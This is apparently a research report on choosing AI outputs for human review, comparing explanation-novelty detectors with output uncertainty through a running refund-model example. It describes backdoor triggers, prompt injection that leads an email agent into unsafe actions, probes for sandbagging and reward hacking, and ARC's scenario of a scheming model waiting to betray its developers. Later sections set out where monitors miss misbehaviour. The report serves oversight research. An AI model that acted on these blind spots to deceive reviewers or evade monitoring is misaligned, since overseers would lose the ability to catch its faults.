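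*How robust are natural language autoencoders* describes a more extreme experiment on Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model. The researchers began training an NLA on deliberately false descriptions. By the end of training, 99.3% of the NLA's claims were implausible, yet its fraction of variance explained was 0.68, compared with 0.70 for a normal NLA. This may be partly because even the false descriptions usually quoted the last word of the text correctly, and that part of a description matters most for reconstruction.

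Denamganaï (2026), in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, proves that no reconstruction score can guarantee that a reader will understand the text correctly. Suppose the verbalizer always wrote "supervisor" for "receipt" and "receipt" for "supervisor", and the reconstructor always swapped them back. The score would stay the same, but a reviewer would misunderstand the reason for every refund. Such private codes don't seem to be the main problem in practice, because Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that paraphrasing the descriptions or translating them into French lowered the reconstruction score only slightly.

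Denamganaï also tested how well an AI judge could tell a true account of a conversation from fluent versions with one or two facts changed. On a scale where 0% is the result with mismatched evidence and 100% is perfect, the judge scored 12% with the NLA's descriptions for Qwen2.5-7B and about 25% with those for Gemma 3 12B. It scored 92–100% when given the conversation itself. Reviewers who can read the conversation therefore don't need an NLA to learn what was in it.

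Denamganaï also tested whether explanations could reveal what caused an answer, using multiple-choice questions with a hint in the prompt. Running each model again without the hint showed whether the hint had changed its answer. A linear probe could detect this from the activations, but the NLAs' descriptions never mentioned the hint, and judges who read them learned little about its effect. If a model's written reasoning also left out the hint, the two accounts would match, and comparing them would not identify the case for review. A review team could run the refund model again without the sentence about a supervisor to test directly whether the approval depended on it, but the team would first have to suspect that sentence.

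## Explanation novelty compared with output uncertainty

A team has to notice a suspicious output before it can investigate it. Output uncertainty is the usual signal, and it is much easier to measure than a model's reasons because it requires no audited set and no access to activations. Explanation novelty is worth the extra work only if it finds bad outputs that output uncertainty misses.

### How to measure uncertainty

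Most measures come from active learning, in which developers choose which cases people label so that a model can learn from as few labels as possible. *Least confidence* picks the cases where the most likely answer has the lowest probability. *Margin* picks those with the smallest gap between the two most likely answers. *Entropy*, which *Explainable Active Learning (XAL)* (2020) describes as the most commonly used, takes all the probabilities into account:

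H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

If the refund model gives approval a probability of 0.99 and refusal 0.01, the entropy is 0.99 × 0.0145 + 0.01 × 6.64, or about 0.08 bits. If both answers have a probability of 0.5, the entropy is 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 1 = 1 bit, the highest possible value for two answers.

With two possible answers, all three measures rank cases in the same order, but with more answers their rankings can differ. Suppose the model can also pass a request to a manager, and its probabilities for the three answers are 0.5, 0.5 and 0 on one request and 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3 on another. The first request is more uncertain by margin (0 compared with 0.1), but the second is more uncertain by entropy (1.57 bits compared with 1) and by the probability of the top answer (0.4 compared with 0.5).

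A team that can't see the probabilities, or whose model writes whole paragraphs, can ask the same question several times. If the model approves a refund in seven runs out of ten and refuses it in three, the entropy of those shares is 0.88 bits. When the outputs are longer, the team first has to group answers that mean the same thing.

Another approach is to compare the answers of several models. *Activized Learning* (Hanneke, 2011) describes a 1994 method that requests a label for a new case only when two models that fit all the earlier labels disagree about it. A related method, Query by Committee, also considers how strongly the models disagree. Explanation disagreement differs from this committee disagreement because it concerns the reasons for one answer rather than the answers of several models.

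A committee can separate two situations that look the same on average. Suppose four models each give approval a probability of 0.5. Then suppose that two of them give it 0.99 and the other two give it 0.01. The average is 0.5 both times, but in the second case each model is sure and they contradict one another. A measure called BALD (Bayesian active learning by disagreement) captures the difference:

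BALD = entropy of the average probabilities − average entropy of the individual models

It gives 1 − 1 = 0 bits in the first case and 1 − 0.08 = 0.92 bits in the second. Training several large models is expensive, so developers often imitate a committee by running one network several times with different parts switched off at random.

### Honest mistakes near a boundary

Uncertainty is most useful when a model has roughly learned a rule but doesn't know exactly where it applies. Suppose a shop's staff approve refunds up to some price that nobody has written down, and a model must learn the limit from 1,000 old requests sorted by price. Labelling the middle request rules out half of the possible limits, and labelling the middle of the remaining requests rules out half of those left. Ten labels are enough, because 2¹⁰ = 1,024. If the staff labelled requests at random, they would need about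 700 labels for an even chance of including the requests on either side of the limit.

The example assumes a sharp limit and staff who never make mistakes. The saving can also disappear if the method has to work out for itself when it has enough labels to reach a given accuracy. Hanneke reports that for some problems, no method of that kind beats labelling examples chosen at random. This matters for oversight because overseers want both a better model and evidence that it is good.

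Output uncertainty is a good way to choose which answers to review for mistakes if the model's probabilities are accurate. Reviewing 200 answers with a probability of 0.55 would then find about 90 mistakes, compared with about two in 200 answers with a probability of 0.99.

Banerjee, Marrinan and Sarwate (2026), in *Measuring consistency via ensemble margin and local prediction variability*, tested committees as a way to choose cases for human review. They trained many copies of BERT, an older language model, to judge whether two sentences mean the same thing. The copies differed only in random details of their training, and the researchers kept 100 that were about equally accurate. They scored each case by

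score = |average probability − 0.5| − average shift

The shift is how far the individual models' probabilities move when the numbers representing the sentences change slightly. With a shift of 0.05, an average probability of 0.9 gives a score of 0.35, and an average probability of 0.6 gives a score of 0.05. A person reviews the cases with low scores.

A single model left about 40% of its wrong answers unreviewed. The figure fell to about 25% with a committee of three models and 15% with all 100, and most of the improvement after three models came by the tenth. But these results depend on a large review budget. The share of cases sent for review could exceed the committee's error rate of about 17% by up to 15 percentage points, so people might have to review nearly a third of all cases. In the running example, that would be about 32,000 outputs a day, and the staff can read 200.

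Banerjee and colleagues also point out that models can agree and still be wrong. Their 100 models started from the same pretrained network and were trained on the same examples, so a gap in those examples could cause the same errors in all of them.

### Why misaligned behaviour can look certain

A model's probabilities measure how likely it is to give each answer, and a likely answer can still be false or harmful. If training rewarded a model for a trick, the model will probably use it readily. For example, a language model that has learned to deceive a reviewer may write a false sentence with a probability of 0.99.

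The reason for an answer and the certainty of the answer can therefore vary separately:

| | Familiar reason | New reason |
|---|---|---|
| Certain answer | The model approves a refund at 99% because the receipt is valid and recent. | The model approves a refund at 99% because the customer says that a supervisor has agreed. |
| Uncertain answer | The model approves a refund at 55% because a smudged date may or may not fall within the 30-day limit. | The model approves a refund at 55% because the customer sent a bank statement, which no audited customer did. |

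Ranking by uncertainty puts the two cases in the bottom row first, while ranking by novelty puts the two in the right-hand column first. If 2,000 of the 100,000 outputs in the running example are less certain than the supervisor case, staff who read only the 200 least certain outputs will not reach it. Neither ranking selects the top-left case. Missing it is harmless here, but would not be if the familiar reason were bad.

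An agent might cheat in only three out of ten attempts at the same task, and its repeated runs would have the same 0.88 bits of entropy as the divided refund decision. Measuring this spread requires running the agent on each task many times, but it could expose cheating that a single confident run would not.

### Unknown unknowns

Researchers knew about confident errors before they looked for misaligned language models. *Identifying Unknown Unknowns in the Open World* (Lakkaraju, Kamar and colleagues, 2016) divides a model's errors into known unknowns, made with low confidence, and unknown unknowns, made with high confidence. The distinction comes from a 2015 paper by Attenberg, Ipeirotis and Provost, who asked people to search for a model's confident mistakes without help from an algorithm.

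In the 2016 paper's example, a classifier learns from pictures of black dogs and of white and brown cats. Colour separates the two groups perfectly, so the classifier may ignore noses and whiskers. It then confidently labels a white dog a cat. Asking people to check the pictures the classifier is uncertain about would not reveal the problem.

Lakkaraju and colleagues designed a search for such errors that doesn't need the model's weights or training data. In their test with photographs, it worked as follows:

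1. Keep only the pictures that the model labels "cat" with a confidence above 0.65.
2. Group pictures that have similar visible features and similar confidence.
3. Have a person check one picture from each group.
4. After that, keep choosing the group with the best record of errors so far, with a bonus for groups that have had few checks.

When it could check 20% of these pictures, the search did better than choosing at random or starting with the pictures the model was least confident about. It also beat two rules that chose the pictures farthest from the training data, even though only those rules had access to that data. After a few checks, the search mostly skipped a group of white cats, because the model had been trained on white cats and rarely got them wrong, but it kept checking a group of brown dogs.

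These results show that finding confident errors requires a signal other than uncertainty. They don't show that explanation novelty is that signal, because the search compared pictures rather than the model's explanations. The white dog would be a difficult case for explanation novelty. The classifier labels it a cat because of its colour, which is also why it correctly labels white cats. If the audited set contains white cats, the explanation for the dog's label is already familiar even though the picture is new. The search succeeded partly because it used what people had found in earlier checks.

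Choosing examples by uncertainty can also give reviewers a false picture of the model as a whole. Popordanoska, Kumar and Teso (2020), in *Toward Machine-Guided, Human-Initiated Explanatory Interactive Learning*, created a dataset of 941 blue points and 100 red points, with the red points in 25 separate clusters. A classifier trained on about ten examples identified only a few of the clusters. Uncertainty sampling kept selecting points at the edges of those clusters and left many of the others unexplored.

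The classifier would soon do well on the points it queried, and its explanations for them would look sensible. Someone who saw only those points might conclude that it worked everywhere. Popordanoska and colleagues call this narrative bias. The experiment used simulated users, but the same thing could happen to a review team. Reviewers who read only uncertain refund decisions and found nothing worse than smudged dates would learn very little about the model's confident decisions.

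### Rephrasing the question

Johnston and colleagues tested a measure related to uncertainty on the models that follow one rule for Alice-like names and another for Bob-like names. They rewrote each prompt to ask the question, state that one answer is no, and ask the question again. They then measured how far the model's answer shifted, because an answer that shifts easily suggests that the model was unsure.

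On Mistral 7B, this measure had an average AUROC of 0.506, which is no better than guessing. Six novelty detectors that used information from inside the model averaged between 0.816 and 0.852. Even on addition, where the local outlier factor on activations scored 0.999, rephrasing scored only 0.544.

A probe trained to distinguish common misconceptions from correct statements averaged 0.642 at separating Bob's questions from Alice's. The detectors that compared new cases with Alice's audited ones did much better, so looking inside the model was not enough by itself to separate the questions well.

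The result for rephrasing makes sense because Mistral had been trained on both Alice's correct rules and Bob's faulty ones. Its answers could be stable under either set of rules, so a stable answer didn't reveal which set it had used. The test also favoured novelty, because the researchers created a second way of answering and left it out of the audited set. Rephrasing might have done better in a test with unclear questions and mistakes the model hadn't been trained to make.

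They tried only this kind of rephrasing, and only on Mistral. The rephrasing measures how easily a hint can sway the model, not the entropy of its answers. On Llama 3.1 8B, the same six novelty detectors averaged between 0.639 and 0.762, so their advantage over an uncertainty measure might be smaller there.

### When low entropy is the warning

STRIP, which Yansong Gao and colleagues introduced in 2019, uses entropy to detect backdoor triggers in images. It blends an incoming image with several ordinary ones, runs the classifier on each blend, and averages the entropy of its predictions. A photograph of an aeroplane blended with one of a dog is hard to classify, so the entropy is high. But a strong trigger remains visible in the blend and still produces the label the attacker chose, so the entropy stays low.

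Using the earlier calculation, predictions on blends of an ordinary image might have an average entropy close to 1 bit, and those on blends of a triggered image 0.08 bits. STRIP flags the triggered image because its entropy is unusually low. A team that used the same score to review the most uncertain cases first would reach the triggered images last, because this reverses the ranking and turns an AUROC of 0.9 into 0.1.

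Keenan and colleagues compared their detector with seven existing defences, of which STRIP was the best. STRIP had an average defence effectiveness of 0.833, on a scale where 0.5 means no protection. The best version of their detector that judged each image separately scored 0.928, and the difference was statistically significant (p = 0.026).

The averages hide large differences between attacks. These are the results for four of the seven attacks on CIFAR-10, the collection of small photographs:

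| Attack | STRIP | Keenan and colleagues' detector |
|---|---|---|
| SSBA | 0.937 | 0.864 |
| TrojanNN | 0.975 | 0.984 |
| BPP | 0.564 | 0.993 |
| WaNet | 0.500 | 0.908 |

STRIP worked better against SSBA but was ineffective against WaNet, whose trigger is a slight warp of the whole image. Blending probably hides the warp, so the trigger no longer controls the label.

STRIP can detect a triggered image only because the classifier remains certain about it after the blending. Reviewing the most certain outputs without blending would not reproduce this success, because a good classifier is also certain about most ordinary images. A team could try something similar with the refund model by replacing the receipt and purchase date in a request with those from other requests. If the model still approved with a probability of 99%, something else in the request, such as the sentence about a supervisor,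 would probably be responsible.

### Choosing training cases by their explanations

Some researchers have used explanations to choose which cases people label. They wanted to train a better classifier, so they measured its accuracy rather than the number of faults people found.

Mondal and Ganguly (2020), in *ALEX*, came close to using explanation novelty. Their method repeats four steps:

1. Train a classifier on the labelled images.
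2. Find the unlabelled images about which it is least confident, three times as many as people will label in this round.
3. Use SHAP to compute an explanation for each of these, and measure how much it differs on average from the explanations of the labelled images.
4. Have people label the third of the images whose explanations differ most.

The Kullback–Leibler divergence, Σ pᵢ log₂(pᵢ/qᵢ), measures the difference between two explanations, where p and q are the shares of weight they give each feature. It is 0 when the explanations are identical. Suppose the explanation for an audited refund approval gives 0.8 of the weight to the receipt, 0.1 to the date and 0.1 to a supervisor's agreement. The explanation for a new approval gives 0.1 to the receipt, 0.1 to the date and 0.8 to the supervisor's agreement. With the new explanation as p, the receipt contributes 0.1 × (−3), the date 0 and the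 supervisor's agreement 0.8 × 3, so the divergence is 2.1 bits.

However, ALEX would probably never make this calculation for an approval at 99% confidence, because its second step discards confident cases. It looks only for uncertain answers with new reasons, which are in the bottom-right cell of the earlier table.

The table below shows the classifier's accuracy after ten rounds of labelling on two standard image collections, handwritten digits and clothing. The number after each name is how many labelled images of each class the classifier started with. The "image distance" rule picks the images least like the labelled ones, without using explanations.

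| Images | Random | Least confidence | Image distance | ALEX |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, 1 | 52.9% | 53.6% | 58.5% | 60.6% |
| Digits, 5 | 77.5% | 81.4% | 83.6% | 83.6% |
| Digits, 10 | 83.7% | 85.3% | 87.3% | 88.1% |
| Clothing, 1 | 50.9% | 63.3% | 51.9% | 64.9% |
| Clothing, 5 | 60.5% | 69.0% | 71.8% | 68.5% |
| Clothing, 10 | 74.8% | 77.2% | 77.7% | 78.9% |

ALEX beat least confidence in five of the six settings, usually by two or three percentage points. On the digits, though, image distance did almost as well, so much of the benefit there may come from choosing varied images. Mondal and Ganguly call the paper work in progress and give no margins of error, so the smaller differences may be due to chance.

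In *XAL* (Luo, Yang and colleagues, 2023), a model classifies a text and then writes a reason for its answer. To teach the model which reasons are plausible, the researchers had ChatGPT justify both the correct label and wrong ones, and trained the model to score justifications of the correct label higher. An explanation's score is the average log-probability of its words. People then label the texts that rank highest on a combination of high entropy and a low explanation score. The 2020 paper with the same abbreviation shows explanations to the people who label cases, but chooses the cases by entropy.

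XAL did better than nine other methods on six text classification tasks. With 500 labels, its macro-F1, which gives each class equal weight, was 74.0% on a task about opinions in reviews, compared with 71.8% for the next best method. On a task about agreement in online debates, it needed 461 labels on average to reach 90% of the performance of a model trained on all the data, while the next best method needed 517.

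In the most relevant test, Luo and colleagues removed parts of the method. Performance dropped on most datasets when they selected texts by explanation score alone. It also dropped when they kept the model's ability to write explanations but selected texts by entropy alone. The two signals therefore seem to complement each other, at least for training a classifier.

XAL's score measures whether an explanation sounds plausible, not whether the reason is new. "A supervisor has agreed" is a plausible reason to approve a refund, so the approval might get a good score. The explanation may also differ from the model's real reason for its answer. People who read only the explanations could infer the model's answer at least 94% of the time, but a justification invented afterwards could pass the same test.

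### Cases that keep coming back

Both uncertainty and novelty can repeatedly lead a team to the same unproductive cases. *Mind Your Outliers!* (Karamcheti, Krishna and colleagues, 2021) tested eight active learning methods on models that answer questions about pictures. Across five models and four datasets, the methods generally did no better than choosing examples at random, and some did worse.

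The researchers found that the models could hardly learn 25–30% of the examples. Some questions required reading words in a picture, which the models couldn't do, and others required outside knowledge, such as the meaning of a symbol. Some had several correct answers. Methods based on uncertainty chose these questions because the models remained unsure about them, while methods based on variety chose them because they differed from the questions already labelled. The models still learned little from the new labels, so the methods kept choosing similar questions.

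When Karamcheti and colleagues removed half the examples, mostly questions of this kind, active learning needed only a half to a third as many labels as random choice. The benefit was smaller when they removed a quarter, and smaller still with a tenth. They could identify the unhelpful questions only by first training a model on all the labels, so the experiment explains the failure but doesn't offer a practical remedy.

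A review team has a different goal, so it doesn't matter whether the model can learn from a case. A question that the model can't answer may be a fault worth finding once, but not 200 times a day. If the refund model can't read handwritten receipts, these may fill the uncertainty queue every day until someone retrains the model. A novelty queue can recover more easily, because staff can add the receipts they have checked to the audited set. But this works only if the detector places new handwritten receipts close to the old ones. In the picture experiments, the methods based on variety failed partly because the models never learned to represent the difficult questions well.

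### Which failures each signal can find

Output uncertainty is better for catching honest mistakes on borderline cases, such as the refund request with a smudged date. Explanation novelty may miss these completely, because the model is using its normal reasons when it makes them. Repeated runs can also catch misbehaviour that occurs only some of the time.

Explanation novelty is better suited than output uncertainty to behaviour that a model produces confidently for a reason absent from the audited set. Backdoors and Bob's faulty rules are examples, and a confident attempt to deceive a reviewer might be another. Neither measure suits the white dog error, because the model is confident and its reason is familiar. Finding such errors takes unusual inputs, or feedback from reviewers who have already found a similar one.

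The division isn't strict, because information from inside a model can also help detect honest mistakes. In mathematics, Gulati and Wunder's probe on activations found more errors than the model's own score for its answers did. But the probe was trained on labelled errors, so its success is little evidence of how well a detector trained only on normal cases would work.

Most of the evidence for novelty's advantage over uncertainty comes from faults that researchers planted in small models. Mistral has seven billion parameters, and the image classifiers in the comparison with STRIP have about 11 million. In both experiments, the researchers trained the model to give a definite answer for the abnormal reason, which partly built in the confidence that makes uncertainty fail. Misbehaviour that arises by itself in a large model may be less consistent or rely more on the model's normal reasons.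 A more informative comparison would use agents that had learned to cheat without anyone planting it, rank the same runs by both signals, and count the bad runs in each signal's top 200.

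## Harmless novelty and familiar misbehaviour

A novelty score can flag a good output because the reasons behind it are new, and miss a bad output because the reasons behind it are familiar. Both errors reduce the number of bad outputs among the 200 it ranks highest. Good outputs are so much more common than bad ones that even with a low false-alarm rate, reviewers read mostly good outputs.

### A thousand false alarms a day

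Suppose a detector flags 80% of bad outputs and 1% of good ones. In the running example, that is 16 of the 20 bad outputs and about 1,000 of the 99,980 good ones. If the staff read 200 of these 1,016 outputs, chosen at random, they find about 3.1 bad outputs a day (200 × 16/1,016), compared with 0.04 if they choose from all outputs. With the detector, they find nearly 80 times as many bad outputs, although over 98% of what they read is still harmless.

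The factor of 80 is roughly the detection rate divided by the false alarm rate, and it barely changes when bad outputs are rarer. If the model produced one bad output a day instead of 20, the staff would find one about every six days, compared with one every 500 days without the detector. But they would have to read about 1,250 outputs to find each bad one.

The assumption that staff pick at random among the flagged outputs is cautious. Staff who start at the top of the ranking could find all 16 of the worst outputs if those have the highest scores, or none if harmless oddities do.

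The 80% detection rate is optimistic. The table repeats the calculation with two results from tests on larger models, assuming the detectors work as well on the company's outputs as they did in those tests.

| Detector | Bad outputs flagged | Good outputs flagged | Bad outputs found in 200 reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented example | 80% | 1% | 3.1 |
| Feng and colleagues, safety classifier plus Mahalanobis distance | 44.8% | 1% | 1.8 |
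| Chen and colleagues, Mahalanobis distance | 41–64% | 5% | 0.3–0.5 |

Signals that companies already use can be much weaker. OpenAI reports that conversations in which the user's mood worsens are about twice as likely to contain violations of its Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave. Doubling the rate would raise the number of faults the staff find from 0.04 to 0.08 a day. Such a signal is more useful for common faults, and OpenAI has AI judges read the conversations in large numbers.

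### New inputs and new reasons

Many false alarms arise because a detector measures something other than what its users want to know. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (2025) makes this argument about detectors meant to recognise inputs from outside a classifier's usual range. Some measure whether the input's features lie far from those seen in training, and others measure whether the classifier is unsure which label to give, but neither measurement establishes where the input came from. Even knowing that an input came from somewhere new would not tell reviewers whether it was harmful, because such inputs can be harmless.

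In principle, mechanistic anomaly detection avoids part of this problem, because a model may handle a strange input normally. But detectors that read activations also respond to the input itself. For example, Feng and colleagues' detector flagged nearly all harmless conversations in Swahili. If 1,000 of the company's daily outputs switched to Swahili and its detector reacted the same way, false alarms would nearly double and the staff's finds would drop from 3.1 to about 1.6 a day.

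### Detecting the attack but not the obedience

An agent that handles email and calendars reads text written by strangers, and an attacker can hide instructions in that text. Researchers call this prompt injection. Sinha (2026), in *Exposure Is Not Commitment*, distinguishes exposure, when the agent reads injected instructions, from commitment, when it obeys them.

The main test used Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, on 240 attacked tasks and 40 clean ones from AgentDojo, a public benchmark for such attacks. In one task, the user asks when the next yoga class is, and the calendar contains an instruction for the agent to send an email first. Each run has three steps, and any unsafe action comes at the third. Qwen took an unsafe action in 141 of the attacked runs and took none in the other 99.

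Sinha first trained a probe on activations to separate the 141 unsafe runs from all the other runs. The probe compares a new run with the average of each group.

| What the probe had to separate | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Unsafe runs from all other runs | 0.736 |
| Resisted attacks from clean runs | 1.000 |
| Unsafe runs from resisted attacks | 0.629 |

The probe had mostly learned to recognise an attack. It flagged all 141 unsafe runs before the unsafe action, but it also flagged all 99 runs in which Qwen resisted.

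The overall score hides this because it averages two different comparisons. The probe scores 0.629 on the 99 safe runs that were resisted attacks and 1.000 on the 40 that were clean, which gives a weighted average of 0.736 (0.629 × 99/139 + 1.000 × 40/139). The overall score therefore depends on how many clean runs the test includes. With 9,900 clean runs instead of 40, the same probe would score about 0.996 but would be no better at predicting whether Qwen would obey.

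Sinha then trained probes only on attacked runs, so that they had to learn the difference between obeying and resisting. The best probe used activations from the two steps before the action and reached an AUROC of 0.853. The earlier probe, which scored 0.629, was of a different type and used different steps. With both held fixed, retraining raised the AUROC from 0.672 to 0.763, which is less than half of the total improvement.

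A classifier that used only the words and word pairs in the visible text reached 0.855. On user tasks that were not in the training data, the probe averaged 0.795 and the text classifier 0.780, so access to Qwen's activations barely improved the prediction of obedience. *Linear probes rely on textual evidence* reports a similar dependence on text in tests on sandbagging (deliberately doing badly on a test), sycophancy and bias. Removing text that gave the behaviour away lowered the probes' AUROCs by 0.08 to 0.38.

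Even the retrained probe would raise many false alarms. To catch 90% of the unsafe runs, it had to flag 34% of the resisted attacks, and Sinha did not measure how many clean runs it would flag. Asking Qwen directly whether it would obey an attack worked less well, scoring only 0.615, although Qwen recognised attacks almost perfectly (0.985).

The original training method produced probes that detected different things on other models. On Mistral 7B, the probe predicted obedience fairly well (0.835) but tended to rank clean runs above resisted attacks (0.282). On OLMo 2 7B, the probe detected both attacks and obedience. Resisted attacks made up nearly 90% of the safe runs for both models, so the mix of cases doesn't explain the difference. A team would have to test separately for exposure and obedience to know what its own probe detects.

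All these probes were trained on labelled unsafe runs, which novelty scores don't use, so the probes' AUROCs don't apply to novelty scores. But novelty scores probably also confuse being attacked with obeying the attack. If the audited set contains only clean runs, injected instructions are themselves new, and a novelty score may rank a resisted attack as high as a successful one. The closest equivalent to Sinha's retraining would be to add resisted attacks to the audited set, so that only obedience was still new. Nobody tested this in the study.

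A detector that recognises only attacks can still help reviewers. Suppose 2,000 of the company's daily outputs involve injected instructions, and the 20 bad outputs are the ones in which the model obeys. Staff who read 200 of the 2,000 would find two bad outputs a day, 50 times as many as if they chose from all the outputs at random.

### When all the answers change

A change in ordinary work can also make good outputs look new. In two of the tasks that Johnston and colleagues gave their quirky models, nearly all the right answers changed from "true" in the audited set to "false" in the test. This makes Alice's honest answers differ from the audited ones too, even though the shift is unrelated to Bob's faulty rule.

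On the science questions, detectors for Mistral had an average AUROC of 0.524, close to guessing. This is surprising because Alice's and Bob's activations were well separated on that task, which usually went with good detection. Johnston and colleagues suggest that the shift in answers may have contributed. But the shift was just as extreme for questions about city populations, where the average AUROC was 0.909. An irrelevant change can therefore hide the difference that matters, but it doesn't always.

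### Reasons that the audited set already contains

The detector in the running example misses a fifth of the bad outputs, which is four a day or 1,460 a year. These misses may not be random. If the detector misses them because the model produced them for familiar reasons, it will keep missing the same kinds of output, however many flagged cases the staff read.

OpenAI acknowledges that it can't yet confidently measure how often its monitoring misses misbehaviour in open-ended real use, according to the technology news site SecurityBrief.

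Suppose the refund model has learned to approve any request that it predicts will earn a good rating from the customer. The reviewers saw nothing wrong in the 1,000 approvals they audited, because every customer had a valid receipt. The model then approves a request without a receipt, again because it predicts a good rating. Even a perfect comparison of reasons would show nothing new in this decision.

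Reviewers can also make a bad reason familiar by mistake. If they wrongly clear a flagged output and add it to the audited set, the detector becomes less likely to flag the next bad output of that kind.

How quickly this happens depends on the score. Suppose approvals based on a supervisor's claim lie 5 standard deviations from the audited average, 3 from the nearest ordinary approvals and 0.5 from one another. The staff wrongly clear ten of them and add them to the 1,000 audited cases. A score based on the average distance to the ten nearest audited cases then falls from 3 to 0.5, and the next such approval looks ordinary. The Mahalanobis distance falls by only about a tenth, because ten cases have little effect on the average and variance of 1,010.

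The Mahalanobis distance is safer here, but it also adjusts more slowly to correct decisions. If the ten approved cases were harmless, similar ones would keep returning to the queue. A team can't choose a score that keeps only the harmless cases out of the queue, because the reviewers' verdicts are the only information about which cases are harmless.

These mistakes are also likely to cluster. Reviewers who miss one forged receipt will probably pass others of the same kind, so every such forgery they see may end up in the audited set.

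### Testing a contaminated audited set

Keenan and colleagues tested how such mistakes affect their detector, which compares changes in loss. They used one backdoored image classifier and put images with the backdoor's trigger into the audited set. The table gives the AUROC for two ways of combining a new image's correlations with the audited ones.

| Contamination of the audited set | Average over all images | Highest class average |
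|---|---|---|
| None | 0.984 | 0.997 |
| 1%, same trigger | 0.979 | 0.988 |
| 2%, same trigger | 0.971 | 0.968 |
| 5%, same trigger | 0.931 | 0.878 |
| 5%, different trigger | 0.983 | 0.997 |

The researchers conclude that the detector can withstand realistic levels of contamination. The last row is encouraging, because it suggests that wrongly clearing one kind of bad output does not necessarily hide another. But a fall from 0.984 to 0.931 matters to a team that can review few outputs. In the running example, it would raise the average number of good outputs ranked above a bad one from about 1,600 to 6,900.

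The version that uses classes started higher and fell further. One likely reason is that the backdoor makes the classifier give every triggered image the same label. The contaminated images may therefore be concentrated in one class, where they have much more weight than in an average over the whole set.

Contamination has a gradual effect when the detector averages over all images. For example, suppose normal images have a correlation of 0.5 with one another, while triggered images have a correlation of 0.1 with normal ones and 0.8 with one another. If 5% of the audited set is contaminated, a new triggered image has an average correlation of 0.95 × 0.1 + 0.05 × 0.8 = 0.135 with the set. A new normal image has an average of 0.95 × 0.5 + 0.05 × 0.1 = 0.48, so the two averages are still far apart.

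Good and bad approvals stay apart because 95% of the audited set is clean. The test therefore can't rule out a motive that all the audited cases share, such as the refund model's pursuit of good ratings. Without a clean majority, a bad approval's losses may follow those of the audited approvals as closely as a good approval's do. Removing the contaminated cases wouldn't help, because the staff would have to remove every audited case.

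### An old motive and a new action

A model's motive can be familiar even when its decision to act on it is new. Christiano hopes this is true of the video-predicting model that secretly wants paperclips, whose goal stays the same when it turns against its developers. If a detector flags the decision to turn, ARC suggests shutting the model down and retraining it on the case.

ARC applies the same reasoning to a model that makes honest predictions but believes it may be in a simulation built to influence models like it. The model behaves normally until a key moment, when it concludes that the simulators are likely to introduce an error and changes its prediction. Its belief about simulations may be present throughout the audited set, but the model never uses it there to change a prediction.

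The argument works best for a scheming model that waits before acting on its harmful motive. It helps little with the refund model, which never changes its strategy and approves good and bad requests for the same predicted rating. The argument is also weaker if a scheming model has already taken small harmful actions that reviewers overlooked, because acting on the motive would then be familiar too.

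Even for a model that waits, the result depends on how finely the detector separates reasons. A betrayal stands out only if the explanation is detailed enough to include the model's belief that it can now succeed. For the refund model, a more detailed explanation could distinguish "a good rating from a customer with a receipt" from "a good rating from a customer without one", and only the second would be new.

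Separating reasons more finely also makes more harmless outputs look new. A receipt from a new branch or a date in an unfamiliar format could count as a separate reason. Under Christiano's rule with an ε of 0.02, each reason must account for more than 2% of the audited behaviour, so fewer than 50 can pass, however the team divides them.

Suppose finer explanations raise the share of bad outputs flagged from 80% to 90%, but also raise the share of good outputs flagged from 1% to 3%. The detector now flags about 3,017 outputs, of which 18 are bad, up from 16. Reviewers who check 200 randomly chosen flagged outputs a day will find 1.2 bad ones on average, instead of 3.1. A team might still accept the lower total if the two additional bad outputs were betrayals that the coarser detector could never flag.

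## Spending a fixed number of human reviews

However finely a detector separates reasons, the staff in the running example can read only 200 outputs a day. They need a procedure that turns a ranking of 100,000 outputs into 200 reviews and uses the verdicts to improve the next ranking. One version has six steps:

1. Give every output a novelty score that takes little computing, then rescore the highest few thousand with a more expensive method.
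2. Group the highest-scoring outputs by the similarity of their explanations.
3. Review one or a few outputs from each group, starting with the groups that score highest. Spend the rest of the budget on outputs drawn at random from everything else.
4. Record each verdict, along with the probability that the procedure would select that output.
5. Add the outputs that reviewers clear to the audited set. Keep the bad ones as labelled examples, which can later train a probe for that kind of failure.
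6. Score the next day's outputs against the larger audited set, and repeat.

Researchers have tested several of these steps separately, often for purposes other than finding misaligned behaviour.

### Near-copies at the top of the ranking

Outputs with similar explanations get similar scores, so a single cause may put many similar outputs in the top 200. Suppose the shop starts a promotion, and 600 refund requests a day mention a discount code that appeared in no audited request. If all 600 score higher than the request that mentions a supervisor, staff who review the top 200 will spend the day on promotion refunds and learn about only one new reason. If they group the 600 and read three, they have 197 reviews left for other requests.

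Staff can infer little about the other 597 requests from three verdicts unless the group is uniform. Three random reviews would miss the problem 12.5% of the time (0.5³) if half the group were bad, and 97% of the time if only six of the 600 were. If a fifth were bad, staff would need 14 reviews to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one bad case. Grouping therefore helps staff find new kinds of failure, but it is a poor way to find a rare bad output among harmless ones that the detector cannot distinguish from it.

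Grouping by explanation should be safer than grouping by wording. Suppose a request includes the discount code, but the model approves it because of a claim about a supervisor. Grouping by explanation should separate this request from the other 600, even if most of its text matches theirs.

The detector can also flag a group again after the staff have cleared it. If it compares each output with its ten nearest audited cases, adding three promotion refunds to the audited set won't be enough to make the next one look normal. The staff could record the whole group as cleared and check a few members from time to time. If a group contains a bad output, they should read more of it. Lakkaraju and colleagues did this in their search for confident errors, returning to groups of pictures in which people had already found mistakes.

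OpenAI uses grouping at a later stage. Sheahan's search for unknown failures clusters AI judges' findings to identify recurring themes.

### A cheap score before a costly one

Two-stage screening, which Keenan and colleagues suggested for their loss-based detector, can save a lot of computing. With a model as small as Gemma 2 2B, one H100 could score the activations of all 100,000 outputs and then apply the loss method to the 2,000 highest-scoring outputs in under ten hours. Applying the loss method to every output would take 14 H100s a full day.

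This saving means missing more bad outputs, because the second stage can't recover what the first one discards. If each stage catches 80% of the bad outputs that reach it, the two together catch 64%. They can catch far fewer when the cheap score doesn't detect a particular kind of failure. For example, the Mahalanobis distance on activations did little better than guessing on the backdoor that responded to biographies of software engineers. A first stage that passed on only the top 2% by that distance could easily have discarded nearly all the backdoored outputs, which the loss method detects well. A team can reduce this risk by filling its shortlist from several cheap scores, one of which could be a probe for a known failure, such as Goodfire's real-time probes for reward hacking.

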